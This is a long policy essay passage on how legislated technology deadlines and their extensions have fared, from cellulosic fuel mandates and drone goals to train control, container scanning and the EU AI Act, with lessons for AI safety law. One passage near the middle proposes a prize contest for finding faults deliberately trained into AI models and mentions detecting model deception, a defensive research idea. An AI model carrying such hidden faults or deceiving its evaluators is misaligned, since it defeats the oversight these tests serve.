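Expensive oil might have kept more projects alive, but the 1987 date would still have been unrealistic. The repeal was arguably also a partial success, since Congress stopped paying for fuel that had become a bad bargain. With a price guarantee, the government pays only if a plant produces fuel and the market price is too low, so a plant that never works costs it nothing. The government lost money on Great Plains because it had guaranteed a loan, which it had to cover whether or not the gas sold.

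### Fining refiners for fuel that did not exist

In 2007 Congress tried again, this time guaranteeing a market. The Energy Independence and Security Act required fuel companies to use rising amounts of fuel made from cellulose each year. Most American ethanol comes from corn starch, which is easy to turn into sugar and ferment. Cellulose, the tough material in stalks, grass and wood, is more abundant but much harder to break down. Pilot and demonstration plants existed, but the United States had no commercial plant. Early that year the Department of Energy had offered up to $385 million toward the first six.

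The table shows the law's schedule, the requirement after the EPA reduced it, and approximate production. All amounts are in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

| Year | Schedule in the law | EPA's requirement | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, later struck down | 0.02 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 |
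| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 410 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

The match in 2014 is less impressive than it looks, because the EPA set that year's requirement after the year had ended. Production grew partly because the EPA decided in July 2014 that gas from landfills and similar sources could count as cellulosic fuel, and this gas has made up nearly all of the total since then. Congress had mostly expected liquid fuel, but very little was produced. Three large ethanol plants opened in Kansas and Iowa in 2014 and 2015, and all three had stopped commercial production by the end of 2019.

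The law had an unusual provision for shortfalls. Each year the EPA had to estimate the next year's production of cellulosic fuel. If the estimate was below the scheduled amount, the EPA had to lower the requirement to the estimate. It also had to offer credits that fuel companies could buy in place of the missing gallons. Before adjustment for inflation, a credit cost the greater of 25 cents or $3 minus the wholesale price of a gallon of gasoline. With gasoline at $2.20, a credit would cost 80 cents.

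So the requirement depended on a forecast, and the early forecasts were bad. For 2010, the EPA at first counted on one company, Cello Energy, for 70 million of the 100 million gallons. In 2009, a jury found that Cello had defrauded investors. The EPA cut the 2010 requirement by more than 90 percent, but the reduced requirement was still too high. In 2011, producers again made no qualifying fuel, and refiners paid about $6.8 million for credits.

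The oil industry sued over the 2012 requirement, and the D.C. Circuit, which had decided the car emissions case forty years earlier, struck it down in January 2013. The EPA had said that it chose its estimate partly to encourage the biofuel industry to grow. The court ruled that the law required a neutral forecast, in which the EPA took equal care not to guess too high or too low. The judges also distinguished the requirement from ordinary technology-forcing. A carmaker facing a strict emission limit can do the research itself, whereas the EPA was pressuring refiners to make another industry succeed.

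Refiners had some influence, since they could have invested in cellulosic plants or signed long contracts with them. But they had little reason to pay much more for a gallon of cellulosic fuel than the price of gasoline plus the waiver credit, or roughly $3 before inflation. A producer whose costs were far above that had no real market, even with a tax credit of about $1 a gallon. Investors also could not rely on the schedule, because the waiver required the EPA to lower the mandate to match expected production. The 16 billion gallons in the law therefore guaranteed buyers only for fuel that the EPA already expected producers to make.

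Legislators could make the same mistake with AI by fining hospitals and banks for using models that lack a safety certificate before anyone knows how to earn one. The hospitals and banks could put some pressure on developers by refusing to buy uncertified models, but they couldn't do the research needed for certification. A law aimed at developers would be more likely to reach the people who could.

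### A third of the aircraft and a third of the vehicles

The closest precedent for a legislated AI capability target is section 220 of the U.S. defense authorization law for fiscal 2001. Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that a third of their deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal did not require AI, because remotely controlled and partly autonomous vehicles counted as well as autonomous ones.

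The goals originated in the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), which added $246.3 million to its bill for the necessary technology. The final law reserved $100 million for joint projects between the military services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. It also required a report on schedules and costs by January 2001, but set no penalty.

The definitions were narrow. "Deep strike" meant the stealthy F-117 and B-2 aircraft planned for 2010 and at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working air defenses. A fleet is one-third unmanned when it has one unmanned aircraft for every two manned ones, so 30 would have been enough for up to 60 manned aircraft.

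The military had no such aircraft in service in 2010. The Navy and Air Force had each begun developing an unmanned combat aircraft with DARPA, and the Pentagon later merged the two programs. Gertler (2015), in *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*, reports that a 2006 defense review ended the joint program. The Air Force turned to a new bomber, and its budget document *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (2006) listed $227.9 million for the joint program in 2006 and nothing after that. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on a demonstration aircraft, which landed on a carrier in 2013. To save money, it then planned a successor that would mostly do surveillance in lightly defended airspace.

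The armed forces acquired many unmanned aircraft, but mostly of a kind Congress had not scheduled, so the total number is a poor measure of the policy's success. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) reports that the military's unmanned aircraft increased from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010. Of these, 5,346 were Ravens, small surveillance aircraft that soldiers launch by hand. Only two were Navy combat aircraft, and they were marked "Demonstration Only". The Congressional Research Service attributes the growth to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where commanders wanted constant surveillance, and to improvements in navigation and satellite communications. About a decade after the deadline, unmanned aircraft made up 6 percent of the Air Force's fleet, according to CSIS's *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021*.

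The ground goal had a different problem. Congress had defined "ground combat vehicles" as those bought through the Future Combat System, a program that GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) valued at $108 billion. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended canceling the program's manned vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program*. The Army ended work on them that July, as its budget document *FCS Manned Grd Vehicles & Common Grd Vehicle* (2011) shows. The law's goal now applied to a third of a fleet that the Army no longer planned to build.

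Even apart from that technicality, the Army was nowhere near a third. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army used robots for much easier jobs than replacing a tank crew, such as disabling roadside bombs.

The ground goal did have one useful consequence. Congress had allowed DARPA to award cash prizes, and DARPA (2006) cited the 2015 goal in support of its decision to hold a race for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert for a prize of $1 million. The best covered about 7 of the 142 miles, and no one won the prize. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million for a second race in October 2005, and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour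 limit. Stanford University's entry won, averaging 19.1 miles per hour. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project.

The prize probably did more for the technology than the fraction set in the law did, though DARPA might have held the race without that goal. The prize set a test that anyone could understand, drew in people who had never worked for the military, and let them try again 19 months later. The vehicles were far from being weapons, and military use took much longer. In January 2026, DARPA said that software for driving off-road without GPS was ready for the armed forces to adopt, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

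### Dates set by presidents and planners

Governments also set such dates without passing a law. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to create a test program for new nuclear reactors, aiming for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. A reactor can do this at almost no power, and researchers first achieved it in 1942. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects from ten companies, which had to pay their own costs. The order was meant to speed up construction mainly by letting the department approve the test reactors itself, without the usual commercial licensing. Meeting such a date can show that officials can approve a small reactor quickly and that companies can build one quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether a date can produce an invention. A reactor that reaches criticality may also still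 be years from selling electricity.

China's "AI Plus" plan, which its cabinet published in August 2025, sets dates for the use of AI. More than 70 percent of the economy is supposed to be using AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan is not a statute and sets no fines for companies that don't adopt AI. But it gives instructions to ministries and local governments, and officials who want promotion have reason to report good numbers. These goals are easier to meet than goals for fusion or cellulosic fuel because the products already exist. The plan also does not define adoption. If a factory with one chatbot counts as much as a factory that runs on AI, China could meet the 2027 target with little change in how people work.

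China's 2017 plan set an older and more ambitious goal, to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Whether China meets it depends partly on what other countries do. AI laboratories also set dated goals for themselves, but no law requires them to meet those dates.

### What a prototype changes

The obvious explanation for these failures is that nobody had a working prototype. When engineers have one, they can measure what is wrong with it and estimate how long the fixes will take. For example, catalytic converters had to last longer and tolerate real fuel, and early scrubbers had to stop clogging. Fusion researchers didn't yet know whether any of their designs could work, so there was little basis for setting a date for a power plant.

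But synthetic fuel doesn't fit this explanation. South Africa had working plants and Great Plains outperformed its design, yet the program collapsed because the fuel cost about twice as much as the alternative. A carmaker could add the cost of a converter to the price of a car, knowing that its competitors had to do the same, but Great Plains had to compete with ordinary gas, which the law didn't restrict. A prototype helps predict whether engineers can build something, but companies won't keep building it unless somebody wants to buy it or has to.

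The laws also differed in whom they could put under pressure. The car standards applied to companies that could do the research and would lose sales if they failed. The fusion and drone goals applied to the government, and Congress would not penalize itself for cutting a budget. Legislators tend to set goals without penalties when the technology is so distant that no company could fairly be fined for lacking it. Weak laws therefore tend to accompany the hardest problems, and four cases can't show how much the weakness of the law and the difficulty of the problem each contributed to failure.

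The Moon landing is the best-known exception. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. Kennedy's date was not a legal deadline, but Congress kept funding the project, and NASA's share of federal spending rose above 4 percent in the mid-1960s. The government was the only customer, so the project didn't need to make a profit. The United States and the Soviet Union had both sent people into space by the time Kennedy spoke, and engineers understood the basic physics. A government can apparently schedule a very hard engineering project if it is willing to spend that much for that long.

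A legal deadline for AI to reach some level of ability would probably have little effect of its own, because companies are already spending heavily to get there. Setting a deadline for safety is more difficult. Researchers can test a model for particular dangerous skills, block many harmful requests and detect some kinds of deception, but they can't yet combine these methods to show reliably that a frontier model is safe. Fusion researchers were in a similar position in 1983, when they could come close to the necessary temperature or the necessary density, but not to both in the same experiment. A deadline for proving safety would therefore be a guess about when researchers will be able to do it. Stronger security and better filters are different, because a deadline for them would require improving things that already exist in some form.

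For the unsolved part, a legislature could copy DARPA's race and offer a prize for finding faults that the organizers had deliberately trained into a set of AI models. The organizers would know the right answers, so they could score each team fairly, and the government would owe no prize money if every team failed. The legislature could then repeat the contest with harder faults and set a legal deadline only once several teams were finding nearly all of them. A method that finds planted faults might still miss those that arise on their own, so the contest would need to include some models whose problems researchers had discovered by other means.

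## Whether an extended deadline still works

A legislature that picks the wrong date can change it later, and extended deadlines have a mixed record. Critics say an extension makes the deadline ineffective, because companies that have won one extension expect another and stop trying. American railroads and the US Army nevertheless finished their work after Congress gave them more time, though nobody has come close to scanning every shipping container bound for the United States.

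| Requirement | Original date | Later changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic train braking, US | End of 2015 | End of 2018, or end of 2020 for railroads that qualified | Finished in December 2020 |
| Destruction of US chemical weapons | September 1994 | 1997, 1999, 2004, 2007, 2012, 2017, 2023 | Finished in July 2023 |
| Best available water-pollution controls for US industry | July 1983 | 1984, then 1989 | Long in force |
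| Electric cars in California | 2 percent of sales in 1998, 10 percent in 2003 | Early steps dropped, other clean cars accepted instead | A stricter successor is in dispute |
| Scanning of US-bound containers abroad | July 2012 | Two-year extensions, renewable without limit | Not done, still in the law |
| US rule on drunk-driving technology | November 2024 | The law allows up to three more years | No rule proposed |
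| No carbon dioxide from new EU cars | 2035 | Same date, but a weaker limit proposed | Original limit still law |

### Two jobs finished late

Positive train control is a system that stops a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone or runs through a switch left in the wrong position. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railroads to install the system by December 31, 2015, on main lines that carried passengers or certain hazardous materials.

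The railroads had to equip locomotives and track, acquire radio spectrum, and make sure one company's locomotives could work with another's signals. By the autumn of 2015, most were far from ready. Several warned they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on January 1 rather than break the law. Congress passed an extension about two months before the deadline, according to testimony by Reyes (2018), a Federal Railroad Administration official.

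The new deadline was the end of 2018. A railroad could have until the end of 2020 only if, by the end of 2018, it had installed all its hardware, acquired its spectrum and trained its staff. The largest railroads also had to have started running the system on most of the territory they had to cover. The U.S. Department of Transportation described the extra two years as time for operational work other than hardware. GAO noted that the regulator had no power to grant more time after 2020.

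Only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018, according to AJOT's *Railroad industry met or exceeded the statutory 2018 requirements*. That year, GAO doubted whether the industry and its regulator were ready to finish even by 2020. But on December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The government helped with about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

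The five extra years did harm. In December 2017, an Amtrak train took a curve in Washington State at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three people. Train control could have prevented the accident, but it was not yet in use on that line.

The chemical weapons took much longer to destroy. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy its stockpile, more than 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents, by September 30, 1994. Between 1988 and 1992 it moved the date to 1997, then 1999, then the end of 2004. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, set a limit of April 2007 and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States used all five years and still missed the extended deadline. Congress had meanwhile set an outer limit of 2017, which it later changed to the end of 2023. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition on July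 7, 2023.

The job took almost 38 years instead of nine, and the cost rose from an early estimate of $1.7 billion to roughly $40 billion. Much of the delay came from a dispute over how to destroy the weapons. The Army planned to burn them, but people who lived nearby feared the smoke, and states had to issue permits for each plant. In 1996 Congress told the Army to look for alternatives to burning, and the Army eventually used them in Colorado and Kentucky. Those two sites held about a tenth of the stockpile. The Army had destroyed the rest by January 2012, but the main plants in Colorado and Kentucky did not start work until 2016 and 2019.

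The extensions didn't stop the work, though the first three new dates were poor forecasts. Congress moved the date three times in about four years, before the Army had built most of the plants it needed. The treaty added intermediate targets of 1 percent destroyed by 2000, 20 percent by 2002 and 45 percent by 2004. The United States met the first two easily and got more time for the third. These targets probably deserve little credit, because the plants used to meet them were already running or under construction when the treaty took effect.

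### Reports without progress

Two other American laws have produced many reports and little else. One, the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, bars any container from entering the country unless it was scanned at a foreign port with both an imaging machine and a radiation detector before being loaded onto a ship. The rule was due to apply from July 1, 2012.

The 2006 version of the law delayed full scanning until the secretary of homeland security found that the equipment worked well enough, for instance that it had few false alarms and would not slow trade significantly. In 2007 Congress replaced this with a fixed date but turned most of the old conditions into grounds for an extension. The secretary can extend the date by two years, as many times as necessary, by certifying that at least two of six conditions hold. One is that the available systems would significantly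 affect the flow of cargo, and another is that foreign ports can't install or operate them. A law like this has a date but works much like a rule that takes effect only when the technology is ready.

In 2009 Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano said the department would miss the date, as Defense Daily's *DHS Will Seek Extension For Meeting Overseas Container Scanning Deadline* reported. The department took its first extension in 2012 and renewed it in 2014 and 2016. It extended the date for all foreign ports together, although the law lets the secretary extend it for individual ports. The department could therefore have enforced the rule wherever scanning was practical.

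The requirement was still in the code in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §982*. In practice, customs officers use shipping data to pick out risky containers, and only a small percentage of all containers go through an imaging machine. Radiation detectors check nearly all containers, but mostly after they have reached an American port, which is too late to keep a nuclear bomb out of the harbor. In 2018 Congress told the department to ask companies for better scanning technology for domestic ports at least once every five years. That order lasts only until the department screens every container and scans the high-risk ones, a much smaller job than the one due in 2012.

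The law requires the secretary to send Congress evidence before each extension, report a year later on whether to renew it, and report every six months on progress and costs, but none of these reports requires anyone to scan more containers.

The duty to write a rule on drunk driving has gone the same way so far. In November 2021 Congress gave NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, three years to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work passively, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube or do anything else special. Two of the law's supporters in Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), complained to the agency that the deadline of November 15, 2024 "passed without action". As of October 24, 2026, NHTSA had not even proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the law.

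NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, gives a serious technical reason. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal limit. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, so a system that was wrong once in a thousand trips would make about 227 million mistakes a year. NHTSA's own figure is "millions to tens of millions", but it doesn't show the calculation. The agency knew of no technology whose makers claimed close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

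A safety standard also needs an objective test, so that carmakers can know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but to develop a full test it wants to study sensors in production cars. No production car has these sensors, and carmakers have little reason to install them before there is a rule.

Congress expected the rule might be late. It let the secretary of transportation take up to three more years if no standard could meet the ordinary legal requirements for car safety rules, and it required a report at least once a year until the rule was issued. The first report was due by November 15, 2024, and arrived on December 13. The second came about fourteen months later, in February 2026. In it, NHTSA wrote that its earlier findings had not changed materially. The law requires each report to include an expected timeline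 for the rule, but the section with that title contains no dates.

Political support has weakened. In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to block funding for the rule by 268 votes to 164 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In June, its Appropriations Committee voted the other way and proposed that the secretary "may study" the technology instead. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which opposed the committee's vote, cites an estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in use (MADD, 2026). If that is right, each year of delay will eventually lead to about 10,000 more deaths, although the first cars with the technology would prevent only a fraction of that number.

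A missed agency deadline like this one can't show whether carmakers respond to extensions, because carmakers don't yet have a duty whose deadline could be extended. A December 2025 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DRIVE to HALT Drunk Driving Act* (2025), would create one by requiring carmakers to make, sell or import a minimum number of cars that meet standards for detecting impairment.

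Automatic emergency braking may provide a better test. A 2024 final rule gave carmakers until September 2029, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". A safety group called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the Transportation Department was also speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. If carmakers slow their work after the extension, some should have made less progress by 2029 than they had planned.

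### Electric cars in California and Europe

California changed its electric car quota so often that it is hard to say whether carmakers met it. In September 1990, the state's Air Resources Board required the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state emission-free in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. Because the quota was an agency regulation rather than a statute, the board could revise it without asking the legislature.

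Batteries were the main obstacle, since electric cars were expensive and had a short range. In 1996 the board dropped the requirements for years before 2003. In return, seven carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and to sell cleaner gasoline cars across the country. In 1998 the board let very clean gasoline cars count toward 6 of the 10 percentage points, and in 2001 it let hybrids count toward a share as well. Carmakers sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the latest version. In 2003 the board rewrote the rule to start in 2005 and let carmakers build a few hundred hydrogen cars instead of many battery cars.

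The quota failed by its original measure. Carmakers had leased or sold a few thousand electric cars in the state, and General Motors took back and crushed most of its own. Electric cars did not reach 10 percent of California's new-car sales until about 2021, even counting plug-in hybrids. But the revisions led hundreds of thousands of Californians to buy very clean gasoline cars, which the board had accepted as substitutes.

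The system of tradable credits also survived. A company that sold more electric cars than required could sell its surplus credits to one that had sold too few. The quota had failed to keep General Motors building electric cars, but two decades later it was a source of income for a new company that built them. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, in early 2013, and would have lost money without the roughly $68 million it received from selling credits that quarter.

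California kept raising the quota, and in 2022 it required all new cars to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrid by 2035. In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed a congressional resolution that revoked the federal permission California needs to enforce the 2022 rule, and the state sued.

The European Union also has a limit for 2035. A 2023 law requires new cars' carbon dioxide emissions to be 15 percent below 2021 levels from 2025, 55 percent below from 2030 and 100 percent below from 2035. The EU loosened the nearest limit first, in 2025, by letting carmakers average their emissions over three years instead of meeting the limit in one. That December the European Commission proposed cutting the 2035 requirement to 90 percent, with carmakers offsetting the rest.

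In November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a 2035 car CO2 reduction target of 87.5 percent. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports that carmakers could also use credits for low-carbon European steel, up to 7.5 percent of the 2021 level, with the aim of reaching a 95 percent reduction. Each small electric car made in the EU would count as 1.4 cars. According to Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile*, the committee's position was more generous to carmakers than a compromise France and Germany had reached in October. On December 7 Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) described plans to drop the duty to offset the last 10 percent of emissions.

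None of these proposals was law yet, so the required cut was still 100 percent. The full Parliament was due to vote in December and then negotiate with national governments. All the proposals would keep the 2035 date but weaken the requirement. If the gasoline cars sold in 2035 emitted as much as the average new car of 2021, an 87.5 percent cut would let one new car in eight run on gasoline, before counting any credits.

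The EU is changing its 2035 limit nine years before it takes effect. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) describes the pressure from carmakers and governments as heavy. Early notice at least reduces the risk that a company will finish expensive work just before the government relaxes the rule. But changing the limit early also hurts companies that have already built battery factories for a fully electric market.

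### What nobody can observe

The Clean Water Act of 1972 had some of the least realistic dates in American law. It set a goal of ending the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. It also gave the EPA less than a year to write rules for all industries, but writing them took more than a decade. Factories had to adopt the best practicable pollution controls by July 1977 and the best available ones by July 1983. Most large factories met the first deadline, but Congress moved the second to 1984 for toxic pollutants and later to March 1989.

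Pollution nevertheless fell a great deal. In Legal Planet's *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?*, the law professor Daniel Farber asks whether the unrealistic dates helped. One theory is that they showed judges how serious Congress was. Farber found about eighty appeals court and Supreme Court cases that cited the 1985 goal, compared with more than 1,300 citations of the act itself. That is about 6 percent, so the goal can't have influenced many decisions, though judges who did cite it took it as evidence of Congress's determination.

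Farber finds two other explanations more likely. At first, companies may have believed the dates were firm and worked hard to meet them. Later, when everyone knew the dates could be postponed, companies still had to ask Congress or the EPA for a delay, and supporters of the law could demand something in return. If the law had contained no date, supporters would have had to ask for action themselves, and after 1980 they would often have been refused. The 2015 train control extension fits the second explanation well, because the railroads needed a new law within weeks and had to accept conditions to get it.

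Farber is still inclined to oppose passing laws that legislators know can't work. Companies and courts may start to treat legal duties as suggestions, and officials in a hurry may skip public consultation. Farber also points to California's carbon emissions targets, which were ambitious but attainable and which the state had so far met on schedule.

When New Zealand's government was deciding whether to give owners of private vehicles more time to comply with a new rule, its business ministry, MBIE, reviewed extensions in other areas of the country's law in *Other examples of extending transitional periods*. In these cases, compliance stayed low until just before the new date. The extra time helped agencies understand the new systems, but people mostly put off the work instead of spreading it out.

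The railroads followed the same pattern if one counts only those that had finished. After ten years, 4 of about 40 had complied, and most of the rest did so in the final two years. But to qualify for the extension, the others had to show that they had installed all their hardware. Before a deadline, a count of finished cases can't show whether the rest are halfway through or not working at all.

A larger problem is that nobody can observe how the same technology would have developed without the deadline. Suppose a law gives an industry seven years and the industry takes twelve. It might have taken twenty years with no deadline, and ten if the government had refused an extension. The deadline would then have saved eight years and the extension added two. But the industry might also have taken twelve years without the law, in which case the deadline achieved nothing. The public record would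 be the same in both cases, since the industry missed the date by five years either way.

The years before a law offer a rough comparison. Federal accident investigators had recommended automatic train control since about 1970, and by 2008 most American main lines still didn't have it, so the law very probably made a difference. But satellite navigation and digital radio also became much cheaper over those decades, and some railroads would have installed a system eventually. Lines that the law didn't cover are a worse comparison, because Congress left them out for having less traffic and less dangerous cargo.

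### Duties along the way

Whether an extended deadline still works may depend on the conditions attached to the extension rather than the extension itself. An extension can require part of the work before the new deadline, or it can only move the date and perhaps require reports.

| Case | Work due before the final date | Who could allow more time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control after 2015 | All hardware, spectrum and training by the end of 2018 | Only Congress, after 2020 | Finished |
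| Chemical weapons under the treaty | 1, 20 and 45 percent destroyed by set dates | Treaty members | Finished, 16 years after the treaty's first date |
| Electric cars after 1996 | Small fleets of electric cars | The agency that wrote the rule | Original quota abandoned |
| Container scanning | None, only reports | The secretary, without limit | Not done |
| Drunk-driving rule | None, only reports | The secretary, for up to three years | No rule proposed |

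The two cases that required only reports have made the least progress, while the case with the most demanding conditions met its revised deadline. The emission limits of the 1970s fit this pattern, since carmakers who won a delay still had to meet strict interim limits. California is the exception. Carmakers put some electric cars on the road as agreed, then ended their programs, because the fleets were small enough to treat as a cost of removing the early quotas. An interim duty seems to help only if the work it requires is a large part of the final job. For example, a railroad that had paid for all its radios and computers had good reason to switch the system on.

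This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Congress could list the steps for train control because engineers knew how to build it and the remaining problems were cost and coordination. Nobody could write a similar list for a passive alcohol sensor that doesn't yet work well enough. Interim duties may therefore be a sign that a task was feasible rather than the reason it was completed.

The container law is more useful here because some intermediate steps were feasible. In a trial at several foreign ports, American officials and their partners scanned most US-bound containers at a few small ports but only a few percent at the busiest ones. Congress could have required scanning at small ports first, and allowed a large port an extension only after it had installed equipment on some of its lanes. The United States can't give orders to a foreign port, but it can refuse the port's containers.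 Threatening to refuse containers from a few small ports would have been far more believable than threatening to close the country to trade.

A similar extension for an AI safety standard would have to require work that developers can already do. A company that wanted another year to meet a limit on dangerous behavior might first have to secure its model weights, give outside testers full access, run the required test on its current model, and publish the score. The score would matter most because it would show whether the company had moved closer to the limit since its last extension. A yearly letter explaining why the standard was still too hard, similar to what Congress has been receiving about drunk driving, would not show this.

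## What has happened to the dates in AI laws

Legislators have postponed several dates in AI laws, mostly before the duties had started. The European Union's AI Act is the most useful case because it sets separate dates for different kinds of duty, so legislators could postpone some and keep others. The act became law in August 2024, and its biggest stage was due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect six days before that.

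| Duty | Date in the 2024 act | Date in early December 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop eight prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 | Same | Yes |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Same | Yes |
| Fines for those developers | August 2, 2026 | Same | Yes |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Same | Yes |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | August 2, 2026 | Same | Yes |
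| The same marks, systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Moved 4 months |
| High-risk systems, by use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Moved 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Moved 12 months |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Same | Yes |
| Stop AI "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | Not in the act | December 2, 2026 | New |

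High-risk systems fall into two groups. One covers uses that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The other covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys, lifts and surgical robots. Makers of both kinds must check their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make the system robust. The EU kept six of the nine original dates in the table, but the dates it moved for high-risk systems cover most of the act's detailed requirements.

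The dates for the bans were the easiest to keep, since a company can obey a ban by not selling something. The first eight bans took effect on time, even though the Commission didn't publish its guidelines on them until two days later.

The final law delayed the marking date by only four months for systems already on the market. The Commission had proposed six months, and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed. Parliament's committees wanted three, and a trade association whose members include Google and Meta wanted twelve. The European Union said companies needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the other transparency duties did not get this extension.

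### Why the high-risk dates moved

The act describes its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a system to be accurate enough for its purpose but gives no figure. Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following one has met the matching requirement. A company that uses its own method has to show that it is good enough.

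In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that write European technical standards, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, came out that month, 41 months after the request, though the Commission had allowed 23 months for all of them. The rest are still in development.

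The drafters spent their first year interpreting a law that was still changing, because the EU did not adopt the act until June 2024. Company employees hold many of the seats on such committees, which gave them an opportunity to stall, as critics of waiting for standards would expect. But slow work isn't good evidence that they did, because standards bodies often take years to reach agreement.

The Commission missed a deadline too. The act required it to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and it was still preparing them when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. When the EU postponed the companies' high-risk duties, it did not postpone this overdue duty of the Commission's.

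National governments were the third source of delay. They had until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the act and approve the private bodies that certify products, and many missed that date. This was predictable. Even if each of the 27 governments had a 90 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all of them would be on time was about 6 percent, assuming their delays were unrelated. The Omnibus also gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can test AI under supervision.

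The shortage of certifiers was a better reason for delaying some duties than others. Of the high-risk uses the act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside certifier. Makers of hiring or credit software can assess their own systems, so they needed the standards more than they needed certifiers.

These three delays made postponing the duties attractive but not unavoidable. The duties for general-purpose models began on time under similar conditions. The voluntary code of practice for those models was due by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties started. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

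Two features of the rules for general-purpose models probably helped. The rules apply directly to a fairly small number of developers, whereas the high-risk rules reach companies, schools, hospitals and public offices across the economy. The original act also delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until August 2026, so for a year they were bound by the rules but would not be fined for a mistake.

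### From a floating date to a fixed one

The Commission did not at first propose a simple postponement. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on November 19, 2025, tied the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards, with backstop dates. It worked as follows:

1. The Commission would formally decide that companies had enough support to comply. It could count harmonized standards, technical specifications adopted by the Commission itself, or its own guidelines.
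2. The duties would start six months after that decision for the listed uses, and twelve months after it for regulated products.
3. If the Commission had not decided in time, the duties would start anyway on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for products.

If the Commission had made its decision on October 1, 2026, for example, the rules for hiring software would have started on April 1, 2027, eight months before the backstop. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have changed the start date for that group. Since only one standard had come out by October 2026, the backstop would probably have set the date anyway, unless the Commission had been willing to rely on guidelines.

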